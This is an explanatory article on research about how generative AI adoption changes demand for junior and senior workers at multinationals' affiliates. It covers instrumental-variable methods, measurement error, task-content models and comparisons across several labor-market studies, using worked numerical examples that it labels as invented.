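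Researchers can't identify individual compliers, because nobody knows what an affiliate would have done under a different head office. But they can learn which kinds of affiliates are common among compliers by estimating the first stage separately for each group. If the instrument raises adoption by 30 percentage points in richer countries and 10 in poorer ones, and the two groups have the same number of affiliates, three-quarters of the compliers are in richer countries. An average effect estimated across all 41 countries would then mostly reflect the effect in the richer ones.

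The estimate also requires that the instrument not discourage any affiliate from using AI. A license could do so if headquarters banned the chatbots that local offices were already using until it approved a replacement, and some offices never took up the new tool. Suppose that, of every 100 affiliates, the license leads 25 to adopt AI and 5 to give it up, while another 5 use AI either way. Adoption still rises from 10% to 30%. If AI lowers the junior share by 2 points at the 25 that adopt it and by 6 points at the 5 that give it up, the reduced form is a drop of (25 × 2 − 5 × 6) / 100 = 0.2 points. Dividing by the 0.20 increase in adoption gives an estimated drop of 1 point, which is smaller than AI's effect at any of those 30 affiliates.

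### When the adoption measure is wrong

Misclassifying adopters usually makes a simple comparison understate the effect of AI, but it can make an estimate that uses an instrument overstate it. This happens in the license example if a search of job advertisements flags 40% of the affiliates that use AI and 5% of those that don't, whether or not they have a license.

| | With a license | Without a license | Difference |
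|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates that use AI | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Affiliates flagged as adopters | 15.5% | 8.5% | 7 points |

The junior share still falls by 0.4 points more at affiliates with a license, because errors in the search don't change who the affiliates employ. But the measured first stage is now 7 points, so the estimated effect is 0.4 / 0.07 = 5.7 points, while the true effect is 2 points.

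The measured first stage equals the true one multiplied by the difference between the two flagging rates, here 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. The estimate is therefore too large by a factor of 1 / 0.35, or about 2.9. A larger sample would make the measured first stage more precise but would not correct this error.

This applies to Chandar and Klein Teeselink's estimates if they used an instrument for a yes-or-no measure of adoption and divided by the first stage. The abstract does not include their specification. If their 1.9-point estimate came from such a calculation, and the invented error rates were right, the true effect would be about 0.7 points. If they compared affiliates of flagged parents with other affiliates without dividing by a first stage, misclassification would probably make the estimate too small.

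A continuous measure, such as the share of a company's advertisements that involve generative AI, might avoid the problem. An instrument can correct for random errors in a continuous measure if the errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the instrument. Errors in a yes-or-no measure can't average out like this for every firm, because a search can only miss a firm that uses AI or wrongly flag one that doesn't.

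The factor of 2.9 also assumes that the search makes the same errors with and without the instrument. That would be doubtful if the instrument came from headquarters' advertisements. Many multinationals use the same template for job advertisements in every country, so a sentence about AI written in Munich may appear in a São Paulo affiliate's advertisements even if nobody at the affiliate uses AI. If such sentences raised the share of non-users wrongly flagged from 5% to 20% at affiliates with a license, the search would flag 26% of affiliates with a license and 8.5% of those without. The measured first stage would be 17.5 points and the estimated effect 2.3 points, close to the true 2, but only because two errors nearly offset each other. A strong first stage in job advertisements therefore does not prove that the instrument changed how many affiliates use AI.

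A yes-or-no measure also ignores how much an affiliate uses AI. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, the average executive used AI for only 1.5 hours a week, so many affiliates that already count as adopters have room to use it more. *How Organizations Use AI* found that ChatGPT Enterprise grew both because new firms adopted it and because existing adopters used it more heavily. Similarly, a company-wide license could lead some affiliates to adopt AI and existing adopters to use it more.

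If better tools lowered the junior share by another point at the 10 affiliates that would have used AI anyway, the reduced form in the license example would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 points, and the estimated effect from 2 to 2.5 points. AI would cause the extra half point, but through heavier use at existing adopters instead of new adoption.

Outside data on actual use would help with all of these problems. With software license data for even a few hundred of the companies, researchers could estimate how often the search makes mistakes and whether it makes more of them at affiliates with the instrument. They can also report the reduced form on its own. The reduced form doesn't measure how much adoption changes the junior share, but errors in the search can't affect it if the instrument doesn't itself come from job advertisements.

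## What do the estimates show, and what does the model add?

The abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* describes the results in words, and Business Standard reports the figures. The abstract's wording gives some idea of how confident Chandar and Klein Teeselink are in each result.

| Outcome | Figure in Business Standard | Wording in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Junior share of staff | −1.9 percentage points | The event study "shows" a reduction |
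| Senior employment | +6.7% | Main source of the fall in the junior share |
| Junior employment | −3% | Lesser source of the fall |
| Total employment | An increase, with no figure | "Suggestive evidence" of modest growth |
| Computer and mathematical jobs | +0.8 percentage points | None |
| Productivity | None | "Suggestive evidence" of modest gains |

Only the fall in the junior share clearly comes from the instrumented event study. The figures for senior and junior employment probably come from it too, since the abstract uses those two changes to explain the fall. The source of the figure for computer and mathematical jobs is unclear.

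Neither text gives standard errors or confidence intervals, so it is also unclear which figures are statistically distinguishable from zero. Economists usually call evidence "suggestive" when an estimate points in one direction but is too imprecise, or rests on too many assumptions, to be conclusive.

### What the figures compare

The five-year rises and falls in Business Standard's article are best read as differences from the control affiliates. The table shows two invented cases in which adopters' affiliates end up with 6.7% more seniors and 3% fewer juniors than if they had followed the control affiliates.

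| | Control affiliates | Adopters' affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Growing industry, seniors | +10% | +17.4% |
| Growing industry, juniors | +8% | +4.8% |
| Shrinking industry, seniors | −5% | +1.4% |
| Shrinking industry, juniors | −10% | −12.7% |

Adopters in the growing industry employ more juniors than they did at the start, while adopters in the shrinking industry lose junior jobs, most of which would have been lost even without AI.

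The abstract's results are also for foreign affiliates, while the article refers to companies. If 30% of a company's senior staff work abroad and AI has no effect on those at home, a 6.7% increase at the affiliates raises the company's senior employment by only 2%. The article also mentions an increase in "overall hiring", but the abstract refers to employment, which can grow without extra hiring if fewer people leave.

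The 0.8-point figure for computer and mathematical jobs is ambiguous. It probably means that their share of all staff rose by 0.8 percentage points, since percentage points normally measure a change in a share. If that share started at 15% and total employment grew by 4%, the number of people in these jobs would have grown by more than 9%. But if the figure means that the number of people in these jobs grew by 0.8%, they would have grown more slowly than the rest of the workforce, and their share would have fallen.

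Business Standard also cites a much larger estimate from Chandar and his Stanford colleagues. In August 2026, they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. Both figures can be right, because the 19% covers only young workers in certain occupations, while the 3% fall covers juniors in general at adopters' affiliates.

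### Do the three main figures fit together?

The changes in senior and junior employment imply a change in the junior share, which makes it possible to check the figures against each other. If *s* is the junior share at the start, the share after a 3% fall in juniors and a 6.7% rise in seniors is:

**0.97*s* / (0.97*s* + 1.067(1 − *s*))**

This is 1.9 percentage points below *s* when the starting share is about 28% or about 73%. The next table shows both cases for an affiliate with 1,000 staff.

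| | Juniors | Seniors | Total | Junior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low share, at the start | 285 | 715 | 1,000 | 28.5% |
| Low share, afterward | 276 | 763 | 1,039 | 26.6% |
| High share, at the start | 734 | 266 | 1,000 | 73.4% |
| High share, afterward | 712 | 284 | 996 | 71.5% |

Total employment grows by about 4% in the first case, where the affiliate gains 48 seniors and loses 9 juniors, and falls by 0.4% in the second. The first case, which has the lower starting share, fits better because the abstract reports some evidence of growth.

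Senior growth explains about two-thirds of the fall in that case. If the number of juniors had stayed at 285, the junior share would still have dropped by 1.3 points. Senior growth explains almost the same proportion with the higher starting share, even though juniors then lose more jobs than seniors gain. Both cases therefore fit the abstract's statement that the decline comes mainly from senior growth.

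The abstract doesn't give the study's actual starting share, which could differ from both of these. Chandar and Klein Teeselink probably estimated each outcome in a separate regression, and separate estimates don't have to be arithmetically consistent. For example, half of the affiliates might start with a junior share of 20% and the other half with 50%. The same percentage changes would lower the first group's share by 1.5 points and the second group's by 2.4 points. The average fall would be 1.9 points, as reported, but the average starting share would be 35%.

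The regressions may also use different samples, for instance if affiliates with no juniors drop out of the junior employment regression. If the 3% is rounded to the nearest whole number, the unrounded figure could be anywhere from 2.5% to 3.5%, which would put the lower solution between about 26% and 31%. The figures are therefore compatible, but they aren't enough to calculate the true baseline.

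### How precise could the estimates be?

The abstract presents the fall in the junior share as a finding and growth in total employment as only suggestive. This difference is expected because companies expand and contract for many reasons unrelated to AI, most of which affect juniors and seniors together. This shared variation makes growth in either group hard to measure, but it largely cancels out when researchers compare the two groups.

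The next table uses the reported figures and the 28.5% starting share, but the standard errors are invented. In the table, the estimates of senior and junior growth each have a standard error of 3 percentage points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9.

| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Senior employment | +6.7% | 0.8% to 12.6% |
| Junior employment | −3.0% | −8.9% to 2.9% |
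| Senior growth minus junior growth | 9.7 points | 7.1 to 12.3 points |
| Total employment | +3.9% | −1.8% to 9.7% |

With these standard errors, the shift toward seniors is beyond reasonable doubt, but we can't tell from the data whether total employment grew or junior employment fell. If the study's real standard errors are similar, the evidence that junior employment declined 3% is much weaker than the evidence that the junior share fell.

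Some estimates measure the effect of adoption, while others measure the effect of the instrument. Raymond and Dillon found that adoption reduced technical hiring by 29%. The instrument, a contract review, reduced monthly technical hiring by 7.6% after a year. From a starting point of about 55 technical hires a quarter, a 29% fall would leave about 39 and a 7.6% fall about 51.

Business Standard's figures are probably effects of adoption too, since dividing them by a first stage would make them implausibly large. If so, they have already been divided by one. That division scaled up their standard errors as well, so it can't have made a statistically weak result strong.

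### Splitting demand into productivity and task content

Chandar and Klein Teeselink's model helps explain why an affiliate's demand rises for senior workers and falls for junior ones, which headcounts alone can't do. It divides the change in demand after adoption into a productivity effect, which is the same for everyone at the firm, and a change in task content, which can differ between types of worker.

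The idea of task content comes from earlier work on automation. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) start from how a business divides tasks between people and machines. Task content shifts against workers when machines take over some tasks (the displacement effect) and back in their favor when a technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

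The abstract doesn't include the equations of the newer model. In a standard model of this kind, a firm's demand for workers of type *g* is:

**L(*g*) = F × Γ(*g*) × w(*g*)^−σ**

Γ(*g*) is the task content of that type of worker and w(*g*) is their wage. σ measures how readily the firm replaces one type with another when their relative wages change. F contains everything that affects all types equally, such as the firm's sales and its general efficiency. If wages stay the same, the equation for small changes is approximately:

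**% change in L(*g*) = % change in F + % change in Γ(*g*)**

The change in F is the productivity effect. With only juniors and seniors, there are two equations and three unknowns. Subtracting one equation from the other removes F, so the reported figures imply that seniors' task content grew by 9.7 percentage points more than juniors' did. But the figures don't determine the productivity effect, which could be 6.7% if AI left seniors' task content unchanged and juniors' fell by 9.7%, or −3% if AI left juniors' unchanged and seniors' rose by 9.7%.

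One way to choose between these answers is to look at workers whose tasks AI hardly affects, such as cleaners or drivers. Any rise in their employment after adoption must come from the productivity effect. In the next table, half of the juniors and half of the seniors work in exposed occupations. The figures for each group are invented, but they average to the reported 6.7% rise and 3% fall.

| | Change in employment | Productivity effect | Change in task content |
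|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors in exposed occupations | +11.4% | +2% | +9.4% |
| Juniors in exposed occupations | −8% | +2% | −10% |
| Everyone in other occupations | +2% | +2% | 0% |

This example also reproduces the shift between occupations described in the abstract, with exposed jobs becoming more common among seniors and less common among juniors. Business Standard quotes Chandar and Klein Teeselink as calling AI "labor saving for junior workers" and "labor expanding for seniors in exposed occupations." In the table's terms, AI takes work away from juniors and gives more to exposed seniors, while a modest productivity effect raises demand for everyone.

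AI can make junior workers more productive and still reduce a firm's demand for them. Raymond and Dillon point out that experiments have found generative AI improves novices' performance on individual tasks the most. But if an assistant lets a junior programmer write routine code twice as fast, and the firm needs no more routine code than before, it needs half as many hours of junior work. If the firm decides to produce more software, it may need more experienced people to design and check it.

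### From the productivity effect to productivity

The productivity effect in this model is a change in employment, so converting it into an efficiency gain requires another step. If AI makes every worker 2% more productive, the firm needs about 2% fewer people to produce the same output. Its costs also fall, so it can cut its prices. Whether it ends up with more or fewer staff depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall.

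The price elasticity of demand measures that response. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% price cut raises sales by 2%. If the firm passes its whole saving on to customers, then for small changes:

**productivity effect = (elasticity − 1) × gain in productivity**

A productivity effect of 2% could therefore come from a 4% gain in productivity with an elasticity of 1.5, or a 1% gain with an elasticity of 3. With an elasticity of exactly 1, even a large gain would leave employment unchanged. Any estimate of productivity from headcounts therefore depends on an assumption about the elasticity of customer demand, which can't be tested with the headcounts themselves.

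The method also assumes that the tasks of less exposed workers stay the same. If AI plans delivery routes so well that an affiliate needs 1% fewer drivers for the same deliveries, driver employment will rise by 1% instead of 2%, and the estimated productivity effect will be half its true size.

A more serious problem is that growth unrelated to AI looks the same as a productivity effect. A firm that adopts AI and launches a successful product in the same year will need more programmers, accountants and drivers. A sound instrument should prevent this growth from biasing the estimate, but any flaw in the instrument would bias the productivity effect more than the difference between juniors and seniors, because general growth cancels out of that difference.

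Sales taken from competitors can also exaggerate the productivity effect, and Raymond and Dillon warn that they may account for part of an adopter's growth. Suppose an adopter's affiliate and a control affiliate of the same size share a market, and the adopter's affiliate takes 2% of the control's sales. The adopter's affiliate grows by 2% and the control shrinks by 2%, so comparing them shows an effect of 4%, although total sales haven't changed.

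The calculation above holds wages fixed. If adopters have to pay more to attract experienced staff, their senior employment grows by less than their demand for seniors would have grown at the old wage. For example, if seniors' pay at adopters rises by 2% relative to other firms and σ is 1.5, the pay rise alone cuts senior employment by about 3%. A 6.7% increase in senior employment would then mean that demand for seniors at unchanged wages had risen by about 9.7%. Country-industry-period effects control for wage increases shared by all employers in the same country and industry, but not for a premium that only adopters pay.

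Accounting data could replace some of these assumptions. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, automation always reduces labor's share of value added, so a researcher with data on wages and value added can look for displacement directly. The abstract mentions only job postings and employment records, neither of which shows what a firm produces or earns. The evidence that total employment grew is only suggestive, and the productivity estimate also depends on the model's assumptions, which may be why Chandar and Klein Teeselink describe it so cautiously.

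### A similar model for earlier AI

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, by Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, also separates AI's effect on particular jobs from its effect on the whole firm. They measured how exposed workers' tasks were to AI and machine learning from 2010 to 2023, mostly before ChatGPT's release. They used an instrument based on firms' past hiring from particular universities, which helps predict which firms could find people with AI skills.

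In Chandar and Klein Teeselink's model, higher average exposure of an occupation's tasks to AI lowers demand for the occupation. The loss is smaller when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can move their effort to the others. For example, AI might do 40% of the work in each of two jobs with ten equally long tasks. In the first job, it does four tasks completely, so the worker can spend the saved time on the other six. In the second, it does 40% of every task, so the worker is less needed in all of them.

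Seniority could matter for the same reason. A senior accountant who no longer has to draft reports can spend more time advising clients, while most of a trainee's tasks may be ones that AI can partly do. That would produce the kind of difference in tasks that Chandar and Klein Teeselink's figures imply.

Hampole and colleagues found that demand fell for the more exposed tasks, but that the overall effect on employment was modest because firms using AI became more productive and wanted more workers overall. Chandar and Klein Teeselink similarly found a clear shift between types of worker and a small, uncertain change in the total. However, the earlier paper found a shift between tasks and occupations, and it mostly covers older kinds of AI. It supports the idea that both effects operate inside firms, but provides little evidence on whether generative AI favors senior workers.

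### How much do the effects vary between countries?

Business Standard quotes Chandar and Klein Teeselink as writing that junior losses "run somewhat deeper in richer and more digitized economies." The article also reports a shift away from juniors in many countries. It gives no estimates for individual countries and no measure of uncertainty for the difference between richer and poorer ones.

Separate estimates for the 41 countries would vary a lot by chance. If adoption lowered the junior share by 1.9 points in every country, and each country's estimate had a standard error of 1.5 points, about four countries would appear to show an increase and only about ten would show a statistically significant fall. A list of which countries had significant declines would therefore be poor evidence that AI's effects differ between countries.

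Combining countries into groups makes the estimates more precise, but the estimated difference between two groups is less precise than their average. Suppose junior employment falls by 4% in richer countries and 2% in poorer ones, each with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to 6.2 points, which includes zero.

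Researchers could narrow that interval by comparing affiliates of the same multinational in the study's richer and poorer countries, since a reorganization with the same effect everywhere would cancel out. This could show where adoption has a larger effect, but it wouldn't measure the effect itself, because the whole company adopts. It is unclear whether Chandar and Klein Teeselink made this comparison.

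The quoted sentence is about junior employment and doesn't imply that the junior share also fell further in richer countries. In this invented example, both groups of affiliates start with a junior share of 28.5%.

| | Junior employment | Senior employment | Junior share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer countries | −4% | +3% | −1.4 points |
| Poorer countries | −2% | +8% | −1.9 points |

Juniors lose more jobs in the richer countries, but the junior share falls further in the poorer ones because their senior employment grows faster.

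Differences in the jobs people do could explain deeper losses in richer economies. According to the World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, workers in low-income countries have significantly lower AI exposure than those in high-income countries, with middle-income countries in between. Payroll clerks, for instance, are highly exposed, while roofers are barely exposed. If AI cut junior employment in exposed occupations by 6% everywhere and didn't affect other juniors, total junior employment would fall by 3.6% in a country where 60% of juniors work in exposed occupations and by 1.8% in one where 30% do.

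That explanation may be weaker for multinationals than for whole economies. A bank's office in São Paulo may have much the same mix of jobs as its office in London. Comparing juniors in the same occupation across countries would show how much of the difference comes from the mix of jobs. If junior accountants also lost more jobs in richer countries, the mix of jobs couldn't explain it. The cause would have to be something else, such as higher wages, which give employers more reason to save labor, or heavier use of AI at each affiliate.

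The effect of income would be difficult to separate from that of digitization, because rich economies also tend to be highly digitized. Only a few of the 41 countries are likely to be rich but not very digitized, or the reverse, so a result that depends on them could change if one or two were left out. The effects could also look different across countries because of differences in profile coverage, in how well a search finds AI in local advertisements, and in how strongly the instrument affects adoption.

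## Do other data and designs give the same answer?

Most comparable studies also find weaker demand for junior workers, either at firms that adopt AI or in jobs that AI could affect. They disagree more about senior workers and total employment. Few find the senior growth that accounts for most of the shift in Chandar and Klein Teeselink's study.

The study closest in method, Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), also infers adoption from job postings. It covers the US and finds that junior employment falls at firms that adopt AI. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) measures adoption by US firms' spending on AI and finds the opposite. The table gives the main figures from these and other studies, but their sizes are not directly comparable because the studies cover different workers and periods and make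 different comparisons.

| Study | Group | Total employment | Junior or young workers | Senior or older workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US adopters | — | −9% | No break in trend |
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish adopters | −11% | Sharper fall among young graduates | Smaller fall |
| Raymond and Dillon | Adopters of GitHub Copilot | No detectable change in technical staff | Hiring of junior software engineers −40% | No detectable change in hiring |
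| Kharazian and colleagues | Heavy spenders on AI in the US | +10% | +12% | — |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers in exposed occupations | No widespread job losses | −19% at ages 22–25 | No comparable gap |
| Klein Teeselink, as reported by King's College London | Exposed UK firms | −4.5% | −5.8% | Little change |

### Do juniors lose jobs, or do seniors gain them?

Hosseini and Lichtinger track employment at 281,111 US firms starting in 2015. They count a firm as an adopter once it advertises for a "GenAI integrator", meaning someone who will build generative AI into the firm's work. Of almost 199 million postings, 131,845 qualified. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had placed at least one such posting, and these firms accounted for 16% of the jobs in the data. To check the measure, Hosseini and Lichtinger searched workers' descriptions of their jobs on LinkedIn. After ChatGPT's release,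 the share mentioning generative AI rose by 1.35 percentage points more at adopters than at other firms, so the postings seem to identify real use of AI.

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. It began to fall at adopters at the start of 2023, and after six quarters it was down about 9% relative to other firms. Measured from each firm's first integrator posting, the decline was 8% after eight quarters. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that affects both groups alike, and again found a gap of roughly 9%.

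The figures in Business Standard imply a similar gap in the 41-country study, 9.7 points. The two studies therefore find fairly similar changes in the mix of junior and senior staff, but differ on which group's employment changed. At the US adopters, junior employment fell while senior employment stayed on its earlier trend.

That earlier trend could explain part of the disagreement, because senior employment had been growing faster at US adopters than at other firms since 2015. If it grew 1.6% a year faster at adopters with or without AI, the gap after four years would be 6.6%, close to the 6.7% senior growth in the 41-country study. Researchers with data going back to 2015 can see that the trend is old, but it would be harder to detect in Chandar and Klein Teeselink's shorter data. A valid instrument would still remove its effect from their estimate.

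The type of firm probably matters less. Hosseini and Lichtinger left out the roughly 800 largest employers, which must include many multinationals, but adding them back did not change the main result. But they study jobs in the United States, while Chandar and Klein Teeselink study offices outside each company's home country. A company that keeps its training programs at home might cut junior staff there and add experienced staff abroad.

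The timing of the US decline is puzzling. Junior employment at adopters started to fall in early 2023, but about 400 firms a month placed their first integrator posting throughout 2024, so more than half of the adopters had not yet advertised for one by the end of 2023. Some were probably using AI before they advertised. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms also cut junior hiring because they expected AI to take over the work. Or something else may have been changing at these firms in 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested one possible cause, the rise in interest rates, and found no evidence that junior employment responds to monetary policy differently at adopters.

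They also counted hires, departures and promotions separately. Most of the decline in junior employment came from lower hiring. Juniors' departure rate at adopters also fell relative to other firms. Their promotion rate rose only slightly, so promotions explain little of the change, at least at US firms.

In another test, Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match each of 355,013 job postings from 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks. This gives evidence on task content, which Chandar and Klein Teeselink infer from a model. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' junior postings, relative to those of other firms, but not in their senior postings. The junior estimate on its own is only borderline significant. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign that juniors were taking over tasks that seniors used to do, which would have offset some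 of the loss.

Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub Copilot is closer to the 41-country study in its sample of multinationals, and it also uses an instrument, the date of a contract review. They find that technical hiring fell by 29%, with a fall of about 40% for junior software engineers and no detectable change for experienced ones.

The 29% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The effect of the review itself, a 7.6% fall in monthly technical hiring, is statistically significant. The evidence that hiring fell is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much it fell at firms that adopted Copilot.

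Hiring can fall steeply while junior employment falls only slightly. The 29% drop means about 64 fewer technical hires a year at firms that employ about 8,300 people on average. The starting share of juniors that best fits the 41-country figures is 28.5% of staff. At that share, if all 64 missing hires were juniors, the average firm would have 2.7% fewer juniors after a year. This is close to the 3% fall in the 41-country study, but the match may be a coincidence, because some of those hires would soon have left or been promoted.

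Raymond and Dillon found no growth in senior hiring, but firms became more selective. Newly hired experienced software engineers had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold a master's degree or doctorate. The study covers only technical roles, and its main estimates stop a year after the review, so it could easily miss a slower rise in senior jobs, or growth in departments such as sales.

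Raymond and Dillon compared hiring in firms' home countries with hiring in India, where many of these firms have engineering teams. They found no sign that Copilot moved hiring to India, where the slowdown was, if anything, somewhat steeper than at home. In software, relocation is therefore unlikely to explain growth at foreign affiliates.

### Do adopters grow or shrink?

The Danish central bank study by Bonin and colleagues seems to contradict the 41-country study most directly. Using survey answers and wage records, it found that adopters' employment was 11% below its earlier path by late 2025, relative to non-adopters, whereas Chandar and Klein Teeselink found some evidence of modest growth.

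Firm size explains much of this conflict. The whole Danish gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which fell about 15% below their earlier trend, while larger adopters stayed on theirs. Most multinationals are large, so the result for larger adopters is the relevant one, and it is compatible with a small and uncertain increase at multinationals' affiliates.

AI's effect on a multinational's small offices is harder to predict. A Danish sales office with 60 staff belongs to a large company but may use AI as a small firm does. If workplace size were what mattered, many foreign affiliates should be shrinking, and the 41-country study shows no sign of that.

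The 11% is also an average across firms rather than jobs. In an invented example, 75 small adopters have 40 staff each and 25 large ones have 600 each. If the small firms end up 15% below their path and the large ones stay on theirs, the average firm is 11% below, but the adopters together are missing only 450 of their 18,000 jobs, or 2.5%. For the same reason, Bonin and colleagues found little effect on employment in Denmark as a whole.

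Their method of comparing each firm with its own past can also make a growing firm look as if it were shrinking. For example, suppose an adopter grew by 8% a year in 2021 and 2022 and by 3% a year afterward, while a non-adopter grew by 2% a year throughout. By the end of 2025, the adopter would be 13% below its earlier path and the non-adopter would be on its path, even though the adopter had grown by 9% since the end of 2022 and the non-adopter by only 6%. An ordinary event study of the same two firms would show the adopter growing faster.

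A hiring boom that ended in 2022 could therefore produce a Danish-style result without AI, but only if the boom was among small adopters and not large ones. Employment at adopters also fell about 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations, where AI should matter most, compared with 7% in others. As in the US studies, firms adjusted by hiring less rather than laying people off, and the number of workers with less than two years at the firm fell about 24% below trend.

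The large Danish adopters moved employment out of exposed occupations, whereas senior employment moved into them in the 41-country study. Both findings can be true, because the Danish figures combine workers of all seniority levels. If an office loses eight juniors and gains five seniors in exposed jobs, it has three fewer people in those jobs even though it has more seniors in them.

The finding of "no change" in headcount among Copilot adopters partly reflects the short period studied. A year after the review, technical headcount was 1.6% lower than at firms still waiting, but the confidence interval ran from about 5% lower to 2% higher, so the data cannot rule out either a small loss or modest growth. Raymond and Dillon calculate that the drop in hiring alone should have lowered headcount by about 2%.

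Kharazian and colleagues matched card and bill payments from Ramp, the expense company, to Revelio Labs' workforce records for 21,559 US firms. They found that firms spending most heavily on AI grew by about 10% after adoption and that their entry-level headcount rose by 12%. Firms that spent little showed no significant change.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also used Revelio's records for US firms, so the employment data source does not explain why one study finds junior growth and the other a decline. The difference must come from the adoption measure, the firms in the sample or the comparison. One likely reason is that firms tend to spend heavily on AI when they are expanding. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and recruit graduates in the same quarter, and Ramp's earlier figures showed that adopters were already growing faster. Intensive AI use may also raise sales enough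 to increase demand for all workers, including juniors. All three authors work for Ramp or Revelio Labs, which supplied the data.

Two other studies are consistent with stable total employment. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, found that AI adoption raised labor productivity at European firms by 4% without reducing employment. The productivity gains were largest at medium and large firms, which may help explain why only small adopters shrank in Denmark. Liu and Webber found no fall in job postings at US firms or in industries with more AI adoption. They looked only at total postings, so their figures would not show a firm replacing ten junior openings with ten senior ones.

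### What do studies of AI exposure find?

The best-known exposure study is "Canaries in the Coal Mine?". Its August 2026 revision uses records from ADP, a payroll company, for 3.5 million to 5 million US workers a month. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It mainly compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed 40% of occupations with workers of the same age in the other 60%.

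Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so their employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

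The 19% was measured differently from the paper's earlier headline figures of 13% and 16%. Those came from regressions that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, whereas the new figure is a simple comparison that needs no modeling choices. On the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by 4 percentage points in 11 months. However, the simpler measure also picks up setbacks unrelated to AI at firms that happen to employ many exposed workers.

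Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. More and less exposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It also appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, which remote work or interest rates would not explain.

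Comparisons within employers can give smaller figures. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues that found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes the evidence as contested and cites studies that found no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models arrived. One study it discusses found a relative decline in postings for exposed occupations, but the decline was not significantly larger for junior vacancies than for senior ones.

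Klein Teeselink's UK study found that total employment at highly exposed firms fell by 4.5%, almost entirely because junior positions fell by 5.8%. These firms also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies. Employment fell most at high-paying firms, by 9.6%.

Juniors would have to make up 78% of staff for the UK study's 5.8% fall in junior jobs to lower total employment by 4.5%, assuming employment in other positions did not change. That share is unusually large, so the study may define junior broadly, or the two figures may come from different samples. If Chandar and Klein Teeselink use an equally broad definition, their "seniors" are a fairly small group near the top of each affiliate.

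Klein Teeselink then studied AI exposure across 39 countries with Daniel Carey of the AI Objectives Institute, a research organization, using hundreds of millions of job postings. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate. They fell more in countries with strict employment protection, where Klein Teeselink and Carey think firms avoid hiring people they may struggle to dismiss if AI later takes over the work. They fell less in countries with stronger digital infrastructure, which looks like the reverse of the 41-country study, where juniors lost somewhat more jobs in more digitized economies.

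### Why can exposure and adoption designs disagree?

Exposure studies also count firms that don't use AI, so they can disagree with adoption studies even with perfect data. In an invented example, half the firms in an exposed industry adopt AI and none in a less exposed industry do.

| | Change in junior employment |
|---|---|
| Adopters in the exposed industry | −8% |
| Non-adopters in the exposed industry | −6% |
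| Firms in the less exposed industry | −1% |

An adoption study of the exposed industry finds an effect of −2 points. An exposure study compares the exposed industry, where junior employment falls by 7% on average, with the other industry, where it falls by 1%, and so finds an effect of −6 points.

Which estimate is closer to AI's effect depends on why the non-adopters cut junior jobs. They might have done so because they expect AI to do the work soon, an explanation Klein Teeselink offered Singh for his UK results. In that case AI caused the 6% fall, but the adoption study's estimate leaves it out because the fall is treated as normal. If the non-adopters were instead responding to higher interest rates, the exposure study's estimate would wrongly attribute the effects of a downturn to AI.

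Bonin and colleagues made this kind of calculation with real data from Denmark. Employment in exposed industries fell relative to other industries, but only about a quarter of the difference came from AI adoption. The rest came from exposed industries having more firms that are shrinking whether or not they use AI. A Danish exposure study that attributed the whole difference to adoption would therefore overstate the effect of adoption about fourfold.

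Competition can make the two designs' results differ in the other direction. If adopters grow only by taking customers from non-adopters in the same industry, an adoption study shows a gain and an exposure study shows no change.

The two kinds of study also tend to have opposite biases. The slump in technical hiring makes AI's effect on employment look worse in exposure studies, and adopters' earlier growth makes it look better in adoption studies that measure headcount. These biases may explain why Klein Teeselink finds falling employment at exposed UK firms but, with Chandar, finds signs of growth at adopters' affiliates.

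An exposure score can also hide an effect by averaging over workers who fare differently. Raymond and Dillon measured how much coding each technical role involved before Copilot, and found a decline in hiring only in junior jobs with a lot of coding. Overall hiring did not fall more in roles with more coding, and junior hiring did not fall in every technical role. Similarly, in the ADP data, employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, not far below the 6% average, and the large gap appears only among young workers.

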